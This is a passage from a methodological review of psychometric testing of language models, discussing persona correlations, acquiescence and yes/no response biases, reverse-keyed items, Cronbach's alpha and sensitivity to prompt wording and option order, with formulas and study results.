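When the rows are personas, a correlation between two items shows how the model's answers vary together as the described person changes. If personas that get a high answer on "is talkative" also get a high answer on "is full of energy", the model portrays talkative people as energetic. This is evidence of how the model represents people, not evidence that the model itself is talkative. Researchers can compare the correlation with human data to judge how well the model simulates a survey sample.

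*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used data from 272 people who had answered 114 items from seven scales in Chinese. The researchers built personas from people's answers to one scale, then asked the models to answer another scale, with a separate call for each item. Only the persona carried over between calls, so any correlations between the answers must come from the personas.

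The resulting table of correlations was not symmetric. In human data, the correlation between two traits such as anxiety and self-esteem is the same in either order. Here, inferring self-esteem from a description of someone's anxiety is a different task from inferring anxiety from a description of their self-esteem, so the two correlations can differ. The researchers also predicted the correlations from the models' activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads a text. Across the 21 pairs of scales, the predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.84 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Both results suggest that persona correlations measure how a model makes inferences from a description.

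The choice of personas matters as much as the model. If all the sociable personas in a set also happen to be tidy, extraversion and conscientiousness will correlate. Building personas from real people's answers at least takes the mix of characteristics from an actual population. If a researcher gives 100 personas to each of three models and pools all 300 questionnaires, differences between personas can easily hide those between models. Sühr and colleagues avoided this by analysing each model separately.

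### Different models

A sample of different models is the closest match to a sample of people. Each row of the data is a separately trained model with its own parameters, so answers can differ between rows even with one prompt and a temperature of zero. A positive correlation between two items means that models with higher answers on one tend to have higher answers on the other. Claims about differences between models need this kind of evidence.

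It still doesn't show that the difference is a trait, because models can also differ in how much they lean towards high or low numbers. This lean creates correlations, just as acquiescence does in people. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models and found that a lean of this kind explained most of the variation between them.

There are also few models to sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates five scales designed for language models with the five BFI scales. With 25 respondents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 in size to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.59 after correction for 25 correlations. The largest was 0.53, between the boldness scale and BFI extraversion, so none was significant after correction. A real correlation of moderate strength could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

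Adding models to a sample helps less than adding the same number of independent respondents would, because models from one family often share training data and methods. Meyer and colleagues counted every size of a model as a separate respondent, reasoning that each is a distinct trained system. That is defensible, but the result resembles a human sample with many siblings in it. The largest panel so far, in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), has 244 models from 49 families.

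Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in Big Five scores, while in the 25-model study, the models' BFI scores varied widely on every trait. Both results can be true because a share of variance depends on what else varies in the data. But profiles from a single round of testing also contain differences due to wording and chance, which can look like differences in character.

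Kriegmair and Wulff's design deals with chance differences directly, and it gives repeated samples a more suitable job. Each of their ten models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times per word, at a temperature of 1. For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, they split the rating into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_i$ is the part of a word's rating shared by all the models, and $\beta_j$ is a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is the part specific to one model and one word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise between repetitions. Separating the last two terms requires more than one rating per word and model. The design therefore treats the models as the respondents and uses the repetitions to measure noise.

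Judgements of words that the models shared accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and judgements particular to individual models for 16.9%. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for a word's pleasantness to 34.0% for its association with gender. These model-specific judgements were systematic, since a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from other models' deviations.

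This is good evidence that models differ in ways that go beyond a general lean or sampling noise. It doesn't show that they differ in extraversion or any other human trait. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in a wider context and whether they predict how models behave in use.

### Is a model an individual or a population?

The choice of respondent depends on what a language model is, and researchers disagree about that. Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or whether its probabilities describe a population from which each prompt draws one member. Earlier research had treated models both ways, and Sühr and colleagues did not settle the question. They treated models as individuals when measuring the tendency to agree, and as populations when looking for factors.

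The case for a population starts with how models learn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters from the text they are first trained on. In this account, later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users interact with it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model, which it treats as a simulator, from the personas the model produces. It hypothesizes that personas correspond to stable regions in a space of internal activity. If that is right, the natural respondent is one such region, which many different prompts might reach, rather than a whole model or a single prompt.

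The same work also gives reasons to treat a deployed model as something like an individual. *Where is the Mind?* calls the Assistant a privileged persona because developers design it to be stable, with particular values and traits, and because it appears without any persona prompt. Another candidate is the "evil" persona found in research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. This persona also recurs without explicit prompting.

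Meyer and colleagues argue for testing each model in its default state, because its default behaviour is most relevant to how people use it. An average across 100 fictional characters would be of little use to a company choosing a customer service model. They still consider the unit of individual differences an open question, and cite *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024), which examines the requirements for using human psychological tests on language models.

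The problem with the argument from default behaviour is that a model's default is hard to identify. Meyer and colleagues used a system message that instructed each model to act as a respondent and reply only with a valid answer. The company's customer service model would run with different instructions. Kriegmair and Wulff note that some providers also offer several personality modes for the same model. A score from one prompt therefore describes the default only if other ordinary prompts give similar scores. Even a researcher who is sure that models are individuals needs to vary the wording to check this.

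When psychologists test a person, they justify the score with data from a group to which that person belongs. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that personality is defined through differences between people, and that the sample behind a questionnaire might be English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model doesn't belong to that group. It belongs to a large population of models, with more than 4,500 on one public leaderboard alone, but the data behind the human questionnaires don't come from that population.

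Even with a suitable population, it can be unclear what the score refers to. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) draws on the view that a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has it and changes in it cause changes in the score. In a person, agreeing with "I worry about the future" presupposes a self that persists into that future. When a model plays 100 characters, the attribute that varies between sets of answers belongs to the characters. Their answers may correlate as human answers do, but the same scale could still give a meaningless score for the assistant that customers talk to.

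## Testing with items worded in opposite directions

If each model counts as one respondent, reverse-keyed items help researchers distinguish a trait from a directional response bias, which is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of an item's content. Examples are tendencies to agree (acquiescence) or disagree. Meyer and colleagues built a test for these biases and applied it to IPIP-NEO-300 answers from 56 language models and 20,993 people.

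### Splitting the answers into trait and bias

The test starts from a formula for a single answer. For respondent $i$ and item $j$, the raw answer before recoding is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level in the same units as the answers. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The bias $b_i$ moves every answer in the same direction, and the last term is noise. This is the random-intercept model used for acquiescence in people, simplified so that the trait affects every item equally strongly.

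Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items is then $\theta_i + b_i$, and the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items is $2m - \theta_i + b_i$. Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_{f,i} - \bar R_{r,i}) \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_{f,i} + \bar R_{r,i}) - m$$

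Suppose a model averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (3.8 − 3.4)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (3.8 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.6. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model at 3.8 and describe it as fairly sociable. One who used only the reverse-keyed items would recode 3.4 to 2.6 and describe it as slightly reserved. The gap of 1.2 between these scores is twice the bias.

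A person might also average 3.8 on the forward-keyed items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is then 3.8 and the bias is zero, so either half of the questionnaire gives the same score.

### Measuring the bias share across respondents

For a group of respondents, the correlation between the two means shows whether they differ more in the trait or in the bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means rise and fall together. The covariance of the two means is

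$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias between respondents and $\sigma_\theta^2$ the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are unrelated and the noise has averaged out, each mean has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

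$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Respondents differ only in the trait when the correlation is −1, only in bias when it is +1, and equally in both when it is zero.

Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for each Big Five trait:

| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models with varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
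| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agreed more with items like "I worry about things" agreed less with items like "I keep my cool". Models that gave higher answers to the first kind of item tended to give higher answers to the second as well. For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

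The last column leaves out the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. Every correlation falls but stays clearly positive, and the bias shares are about 78% to 87%. Leftover noise can't explain the contrast between models and people either, because it pulls both correlations towards zero, making the two groups look more alike.

#### Larger and proprietary models

Across the 46 models with public weights, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly less bias. The correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not statistically significant for any trait. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the data don't rule out a modest decline in bias as models get larger.

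The ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, had less bias than the others. The difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average person, reasoning that this removes noise from the human side, and found more bias in both open and proprietary models. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because averaging thousands of people cancels upward biases against downward ones, while a single model's bias remains. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and on two of the five traits it shows no difference between people and proprietary models.

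Ten closed models are too few to estimate a reliable bias share for that group. Their correlations were positive but weaker than those of the open models. The bias share of 81% to 90% therefore mostly describes models with at most 70 billion parameters, and may overstate the role of bias in the systems most people use.

### How bias alone produces a high alpha

Researchers often defend a personality score for a language model by reporting a high Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of $k$ items whose average correlation after recoding is $\bar r$, Meyer and colleagues use the form

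$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.40 give an alpha of 4/4.6 = 0.87, and sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.10 give the same value. Both scales are well above the 0.7 that many researchers treat as acceptable.

Suppose respondents don't differ in the trait at all, and bias accounts for 40% of the variance of each item and noise for the rest. Any two items with the same key correlate at +0.40, because the bias moves both answers together. When the keys differ, recoding reverses one of the answers, so those pairs correlate at −0.40. The average correlation depends on how many pairs of each kind the scale contains. The table shows the result for ten items, next to the result for respondents who have no bias and whose differences in the trait account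 for 40% of the variance.

| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Average correlation, bias only | Alpha, bias only | Alpha, trait only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.74 | 0.87 |

Without reverse-keyed items, the two groups of respondents have the same alpha, and no other statistic calculated from the correlations could tell them apart. On a balanced scale, alpha is negative for the biased group, although its members answer exactly as before. Alpha can fall below zero because it is calculated from correlations and isn't a proportion when its assumptions fail.

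One of those assumptions is that a single trait explains the correlations within a scale. Sühr and colleagues found average alphas between 0.70 and 0.94 when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the BFI-2 as fictional people. But the factor model behind those figures fitted the answers poorly, and they concluded that the alphas were not evidence of reliability.

#### Consistency on 29 scales and tasks

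If bias drives the answers, consistency should fall as the share of reverse-keyed items rises, as it does in the table. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, and 24 from a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people.

A task can have reverse-keyed items too. In a choice between two gambles, the riskier one may be option A in some problems and option B in others. A respondent who likes risk will tend to pick the risky gamble whichever letter it has, while one who favours the letter B will pick it mostly when it is option B. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the share of items on which the trait and the bias favour opposite answers.

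In models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average inter-item correlations (a correlation of −0.95). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

The same correlation across instruments was −0.41 in people. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on one-directional instruments and more consistent on balanced ones. Some decline in consistency is normal even in people, who have a slight bias of their own and find reversed items harder to answer. But human answers on balanced scales are still consistent, so they must reflect more than that bias.

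The correlation across 29 instruments could have other causes, but differences in how narrow their subjects are is unlikely to be the main one. Instruments without reverse-keyed items might cover narrower subjects, which would make anyone's answers more consistent, but people answered the same instruments and showed a much weaker trend. Meyer and colleagues found further evidence against this explanation when they scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within instruments separately. The average person's two profiles nearly coincided, while the models' profiles diverged, including those of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

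The divergence was larger for risk than for personality. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality questionnaires than about risk questionnaires, though they did not test this. One of the gambling tasks also complicates the comparison. The position of its risky option varies with whether the gamble involves gains or losses, so a respondent who takes risks only to avoid losses could look biased towards one position.

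#### Checks on prompts and negation

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read the answer from the model's text or its probabilities, and whether the options ran from low to high or high to low. The correlation across instruments stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters made little difference in any condition. Meyer and colleagues tested the proprietary models only in the main condition, so these checks cover only the open models.

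Reversing the options on every item did not help, since a preference for one option still moves every answer in the same direction. If the options were reversed on only half the items, a respondent who favours the number 5 would agree with half the items and disagree with the other half, even if the items were all worded in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues propose this as an easy way to separate bias from trait, but they haven't tried it.

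They also checked whether the pattern arose only because the models misread negations, which language models often handle badly, and found that it did not. When they kept only the reverse-keyed items without a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by −0.03 to +0.08. One of the impulsiveness questionnaires in the risk battery, which has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items, also followed the general pattern.

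### What a high bias share leaves open

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because the bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. Suppose developers have trained every model in a panel to be kind. The models' agreeableness levels might average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their biases have a standard deviation of 0.3. The bias share is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 90%. In a group of people, the standard deviation might be 0.6 for agreeableness and 0.2 for bias, which gives a bias share of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 10%.

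The models in this example lean only 1.5 times as much as the people. All of them are agreeable, and a balanced scale would show it, but they are agreeable to nearly the same degree, so this trait contributes almost nothing to the differences between their scores. A bias share of 90% therefore means that ranking models by their scores on one half of the questionnaire would mostly rank them by bias. It doesn't mean that 90% of a model's score is bias, or that the model has no traits.

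Meyer and colleagues can partly answer this, because the models in their panel do not look like the ones in the example. On every trait they measured, the estimates clustered near the midpoint, with no sign of a strong trait common to all the models. If training had made the whole panel markedly agreeable or calm, $\hat\theta$ would be far from 3 on those scales.

A trait estimate near 3 is hard to interpret, however. A model that ignores the items and always answers 4 has a trait estimate of exactly 3, as does one that weighs every item and really is moderate. A large bias also forces the estimate towards the midpoint. Since both means have to lie between 1 and 5,

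$$|\hat\theta_i - 3| + |\hat b_i| \le 2$$

A model with a bias of 1.5 can't have a trait estimate above 3.5 or below 2.5, whatever its dispositions. The bias therefore causes some of the clustering, and that part isn't separate evidence that traits are absent. The least biased models are the most informative because the limits of the scale hardly constrain their trait estimates.

A respondent can also truthfully reject some items in both directions, as a person of average height can deny being tall and deny being short. "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life. A model that rejects both this statement and its opposite gets a negative bias in this analysis, although neither answer is wrong. Such items can't explain the models with a positive bias, which accepted both statements, or the models that never changed their answer.

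Meyer and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their formula leaves out differences in how easy items are to agree with, and any tendency to choose extreme or middle options. They tested each model only in its default state, at temperature zero and after instruction training, on two subjects. They say it's too early to conclude that language models lack dispositions, because questionnaires written for people may be the wrong instrument.

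Kriegmair and Wulff's findings on word ratings support that caution. They found stable differences between models, although the lean was also large on some subjects, most noticeably when the models rated how moral a word was. A model can have both a strong lean and stable judgements of its own. The Big Five results show only that the lean dominates when models describe themselves on these items.

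Meyer and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that the profiles are artefacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". That is true of profiles that change when a researcher swaps forward-keyed items for reverse-keyed ones. But they also found that the direction and size of a model's bias were fairly stable within one kind of questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and tasks. So the bias is a property of the model in combination with a format, though it is not the trait the questionnaire is named after.

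### Which way models lean

Studies disagree about the direction of the bias. Sühr and colleagues found a lean towards agreement in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Their "agree bias" is the mean of the forward-keyed items minus the mean of the reverse-keyed items after recoding:

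$$a_i = \bar R_{f,i} - (6 - \bar R_{r,i}) = 2\,\hat b_i$$

The average person scored close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. This measure is twice the half-sum, so the models' scores correspond to biases of 0.3 to 0.75 in Meyer and colleagues' units. The difference from people was statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not for GPT-4, although GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89% of the human sample.

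Sühr and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback might make models lean towards agreement, if the people who rate answers prefer models that agree with them. Nearly all chat models would then lean the same way, but in Meyer and colleagues' much larger panel, some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. Sühr and colleagues' three models are also weak evidence for a general rule, because all three would lean towards agreement one time in eight even if models were equally likely to lean either way.

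#### A bias towards "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported a different bias, towards the word "no". Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions required a yes or no answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?".

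In English, all five models gave the negative answer 31% to 203% more often when the neutral question became a yes/no question. Braun also counted more "no" answers in the "disagree" version for four of the five models, and concluded that models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The "disagree" version does not support that conclusion. Braun compared its "no" answers with the "void" answers to the neutral question. But someone who thinks a clause is valid should answer "no" when asked whether they disagree that it is valid, so the right comparison is with the "valid" answers. GPT-4o chose the equivalent of "valid" 2,129 times in the neutral version but said "no" only 1,476 times in the "disagree" version. The other four models also said "no" less often than they had chosen the equivalent of "valid" in the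 neutral version.

The "agree" and "disagree" versions form a forward-reverse pair, so the half-sum test applies to them directly. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, and so to half of all the questions. These are the results for Braun's 3,394 English questions:

| Model | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | "Yes" across both |
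|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. The shift between the neutral and yes/no versions is real, but it has other possible causes. The neutral version always listed the same kind of answer first. On one task, about caps on liability, the smaller Llama model chose the first answer 1,241 times out of 1,246, although that answer was correct only half the time. When the question changed to yes or no, its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, and many of its new "no" answers were correct.

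Better evidence for a preference for "no" comes from asking each question in both directions. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, short moral stories in six languages and asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. In all 48 combinations of model and language, the models endorsed a judgement less often when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The average gap was about 22 percentage points.

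Part of that gap may be reasonable, since an act can be neither right nor wrong. The preference also changed direction in 19 of the 48 combinations when the question was negative, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", if a "yes" counts as "wrong". The sentences after the "yes" or "no" often expressed the same judgement of the act as before, so the change was mostly in how the models used those two words rather than in their judgement of it.

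#### What could reconcile the results

The answer format probably explains much of the disagreement. Lu, Zhang and Wang (*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, judge 210 statements about values while imitating survey respondents. The models supported 74.5% of the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Support also fell when the answers were 1 and 0, to 65.7% or 58.7% depending on which number meant support, so a bias against the word "yes" can't fully explain the drop.

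In a second task, the models judged whether news headlines were positive. They called 39.9% of them positive on a rating scale, 24.6% when choosing between two neutral letters, and 59.3% when "no" stood for positive. The models therefore tended to judge negatively in a two-way choice and, in this task, also had a separate preference for the answer "no". A rating scale like the one Sühr and colleagues used could not reveal either tendency.

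Even when a question has only two possible answers, a model's preference can depend on how they are worded and ordered. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separately varied the answer words, their order and their meaning for ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, leaned strongly towards "no", scoring −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Most of this lean came from the word itself and the rest from its position. When letters replaced the words, the model had no clear preference for approving or disapproving.

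GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had almost no overall lean with yes/no answers, but with letters it leaned towards whichever one meant approval, at +0.42. The bias $b_i$ in the forward-reverse test mixes such preferences in the same way. On a numbered scale, the half-sum is the same whether it comes from a tendency to choose high numbers, the word "agree" or the last option in the list.

The subject of the question may also matter. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted factual questions by whether a model knew the answer. The four models they tested favoured "no" most when they didn't know the answer, and adding an "I don't know" option generally reduced the effect. A model asked whether it enjoys parties has no fact about itself to look up, so it might fall back on "no" too. Nobody has shown that this happens with personality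 items, and on a rating scale the model might fall back on a different option.

Differences between older and newer models could also contribute. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices such as a name for a cat. When the question "Is Luna the better choice?" became "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree more and newer ones less. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters removed much of the older models' extra agreement, which suggests that part of it was a bias toward the word "yes".

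That would fit a tendency to agree in the models of 2023 and more mixed results in later ones. But the trend depended on how the neutral question was worded. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, the "right?" version reduced agreement in models of every generation, and the difference between old and new models disappeared. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) also reports that many models do say "yes" more often when the question invites agreement.

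The source of the bias is still unclear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from training models to please users, because such training should push every model towards agreement, and they found that some models lean towards disagreement. Their result means that a shared push towards agreement can't be the full explanation. Training could still be a cause, since developers use different methods that could push their models in different directions. Comparing models before and after instruction training would help, but Meyer and colleagues tested only the finished versions.

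## Rephrasing items and changing the answer options

Reverse-keyed items can show that a model tends to choose one end of the scale, but not whether it does so because of the high numbers, the word "agree" or the option's position at the end of the list. To separate these causes, researchers keep the content of an item fixed and change how they present it. They can paraphrase the item, reword the instruction, relabel or reorder the options, or ask for a different kind of answer.

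If a score reflects a trait, most changes to an item's wording or answer options should make little difference to it. The researcher first has to match the answers by meaning, so that "strongly agree" counts as 5 whether its label was 5, 1 or A. Rammstedt and Krebs found that changing the order of the options had mostly small effects in people. Paraphrasing can legitimately change the answers more. "I am afraid of many things" is harder to agree with than "I worry about things", but respondents who score high on one version should still score high on the other.

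### Rewording the item and the instruction

Paraphrases are especially useful with language models because the original questionnaire may be in a model's training data. In 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave 12 models alternate forms of an anxiety questionnaire, with shuffled answer options, and found acceptable reliability in only six, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

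Larger changes of wording can still change newer models' answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which models were asked whether they would divert a runaway trolley, and then given the same dilemma as a plane crash. GPT-4o chose to act in 100% of its answers about the trolley but only 75% of those about the plane. The largest Qwen 2.5 model went from 100% to 46%. A plane crash differs from a trolley in more than wording, so some of this change may be reasonable.

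The best-known test of instructions is from 2023. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models. They took three prompts from earlier studies, each of which had used only one. ChatGPT's average scores were as follows:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
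|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, A = very accurate | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Numbers, 1 = very much like me | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| No list of options, 1 = agree and 5 = disagree | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |

Gupta and colleagues compared the prompts in pairs on every trait, making 15 comparisons per model. The difference was statistically significant in 11 comparisons each for the smallest and largest Llama models, all 15 for the middle one, and at least 14 for ChatGPT.

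ChatGPT's scores on all five traits moved together, which suggests a change in how readily it agreed with the items. With the lettered prompt, it scored very high on both extraversion and neuroticism. Recoding should cancel most of such a shift on a questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the scores may be averages of unrecoded answers. A result from the 13-billion-parameter Llama model also suggests this. With the lettered options reversed, it scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items, which is what one repeated answer produces without recoding. If the answers were not recoded, the study shows that agreement depends heavily on the prompt but provides less evidence about recoded trait scores.

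In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 693 statements from 39 questionnaires to 17 models and asked for a yes or no. Even adding a single space after the final colon cut the share of valid answers by Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 100% to zero. This is probably because many models store a word together with the space before it, so the usual next token fits poorly after a prompt that already ends in a space.

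Some models gave valid answers but changed them when the prompt's format changed. When the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave valid answers 94% of the time but repeated its original answer for only 33% of the statements, less than the 50% expected from random yes/no answers. GPT-4 kept 88% of its answers after this change and between 91% and 95% after changes to spacing, separators and the word "Answer". The largest FLAN-T5 model, which is small by current standards, kept at least 96% after each of these changes. Shu and colleagues also changed the answer words from yes/no to true/false, swapped their order and negated the statements. Most models handled negation poorly.

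### Why 2,500 settings looked stable

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the BFI to GPT-3.5 in every combination of five instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five sets of labels and two option orders, 2,500 settings in all. The instructions included all three that Gupta and colleagues had used.

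Across these settings, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Huang and colleagues also compared the average score for each choice, such as English or lettered options, with the average for all the alternatives. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 points. They concluded that the BFI was reliable enough for GPT-3.5, and reported that GPT-4, Gemini and a small Llama 3.1 model also answered consistently.

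Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Gupta and colleagues compared single prompts, while Huang and colleagues mostly compared averages over hundreds of settings, in which opposite effects can cancel. For example, if reversing the options raises a score by 0.6 when they are labelled with numbers and lowers it by 0.6 when they are labelled with letters, reversing them appears to have no effect on the average.

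Of the 2,500 settings, 77 gave clearly unusual profiles. Nearly all of these combined numerals, options that ran from agree to disagree, and a prompt in Arabic or Chinese, though no single factor stood out.

The studies also used different standards of comparison. Huang and colleagues compared one model's variation across formats with the variation between people. That is a fair test of whether the answers are random, but a company choosing between two models needs the variation across formats to be smaller than the difference between the models. If a model's extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across formats, the difference between its scores in two randomly chosen formats would have a standard deviation of about 0.57, which could easily hide a real difference of 0.3 between models.

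Finally, Huang and colleagues showed the model 17 to 27 items at a time, so it could adjust each answer to the others. Gupta and colleagues asked about each item separately.

The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-3.5 had a typical way of answering the BFI, but a single prompt was a poor way to find it. Averaging over many formats, as Huang and colleagues did, gives a much better estimate. This doesn't show that the typical answer reflects personality, because averaging would also preserve a steady tendency to agree.

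### Labels and the order of options

A position bias is a preference for a place in the list of answer options, such as the top, while a label bias is a preference for a symbol, such as "A" or "5". The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary questionnaire because A always comes first.

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, found an extreme case in older base models. GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate", the option labelled A, for 98.9% of about 1,000 personality items. Its openness score was still 3.38, close to the human average of 3.44, because reverse scoring turned many of the 5s into 1s. When the researchers reversed the options, openness fell to 2.62 and neuroticism fell from 3.60 to 2.38. For each trait, the two scores add up to approximately 6, as they would if the model had kept choosing A when it meant "very inaccurate".

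In the study by Gupta and colleagues, ChatGPT's extraversion score averaged 2.47 when 1 meant agree and 3.60 when 5 meant agree. For all five traits, the two averages added up to between 5.90 and 6.17. These results fit two explanations, depending on how the researchers scored the answers. If they recoded the answers so that each number meant the same thing in both versions, ChatGPT ignored the scale and gave much the same numbers whatever they stood for. If they averaged the numbers as written, ChatGPT answered consistently, expressing the same mild agreement on extraversion both times.

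Song and colleagues proposed that a score should be called reliable only if it stays the same when the answer options are reversed. They added that this isn't enough, because in the cases where order made no difference, the models gave the same answer whatever the item described.

#### Reversed options in later tests

Chat models are also sensitive to option order, though less so than GPT-NeoX. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, reversed the BFI's answer options and measured how well the two sets of answers agreed. The weighted kappa was 0.401, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

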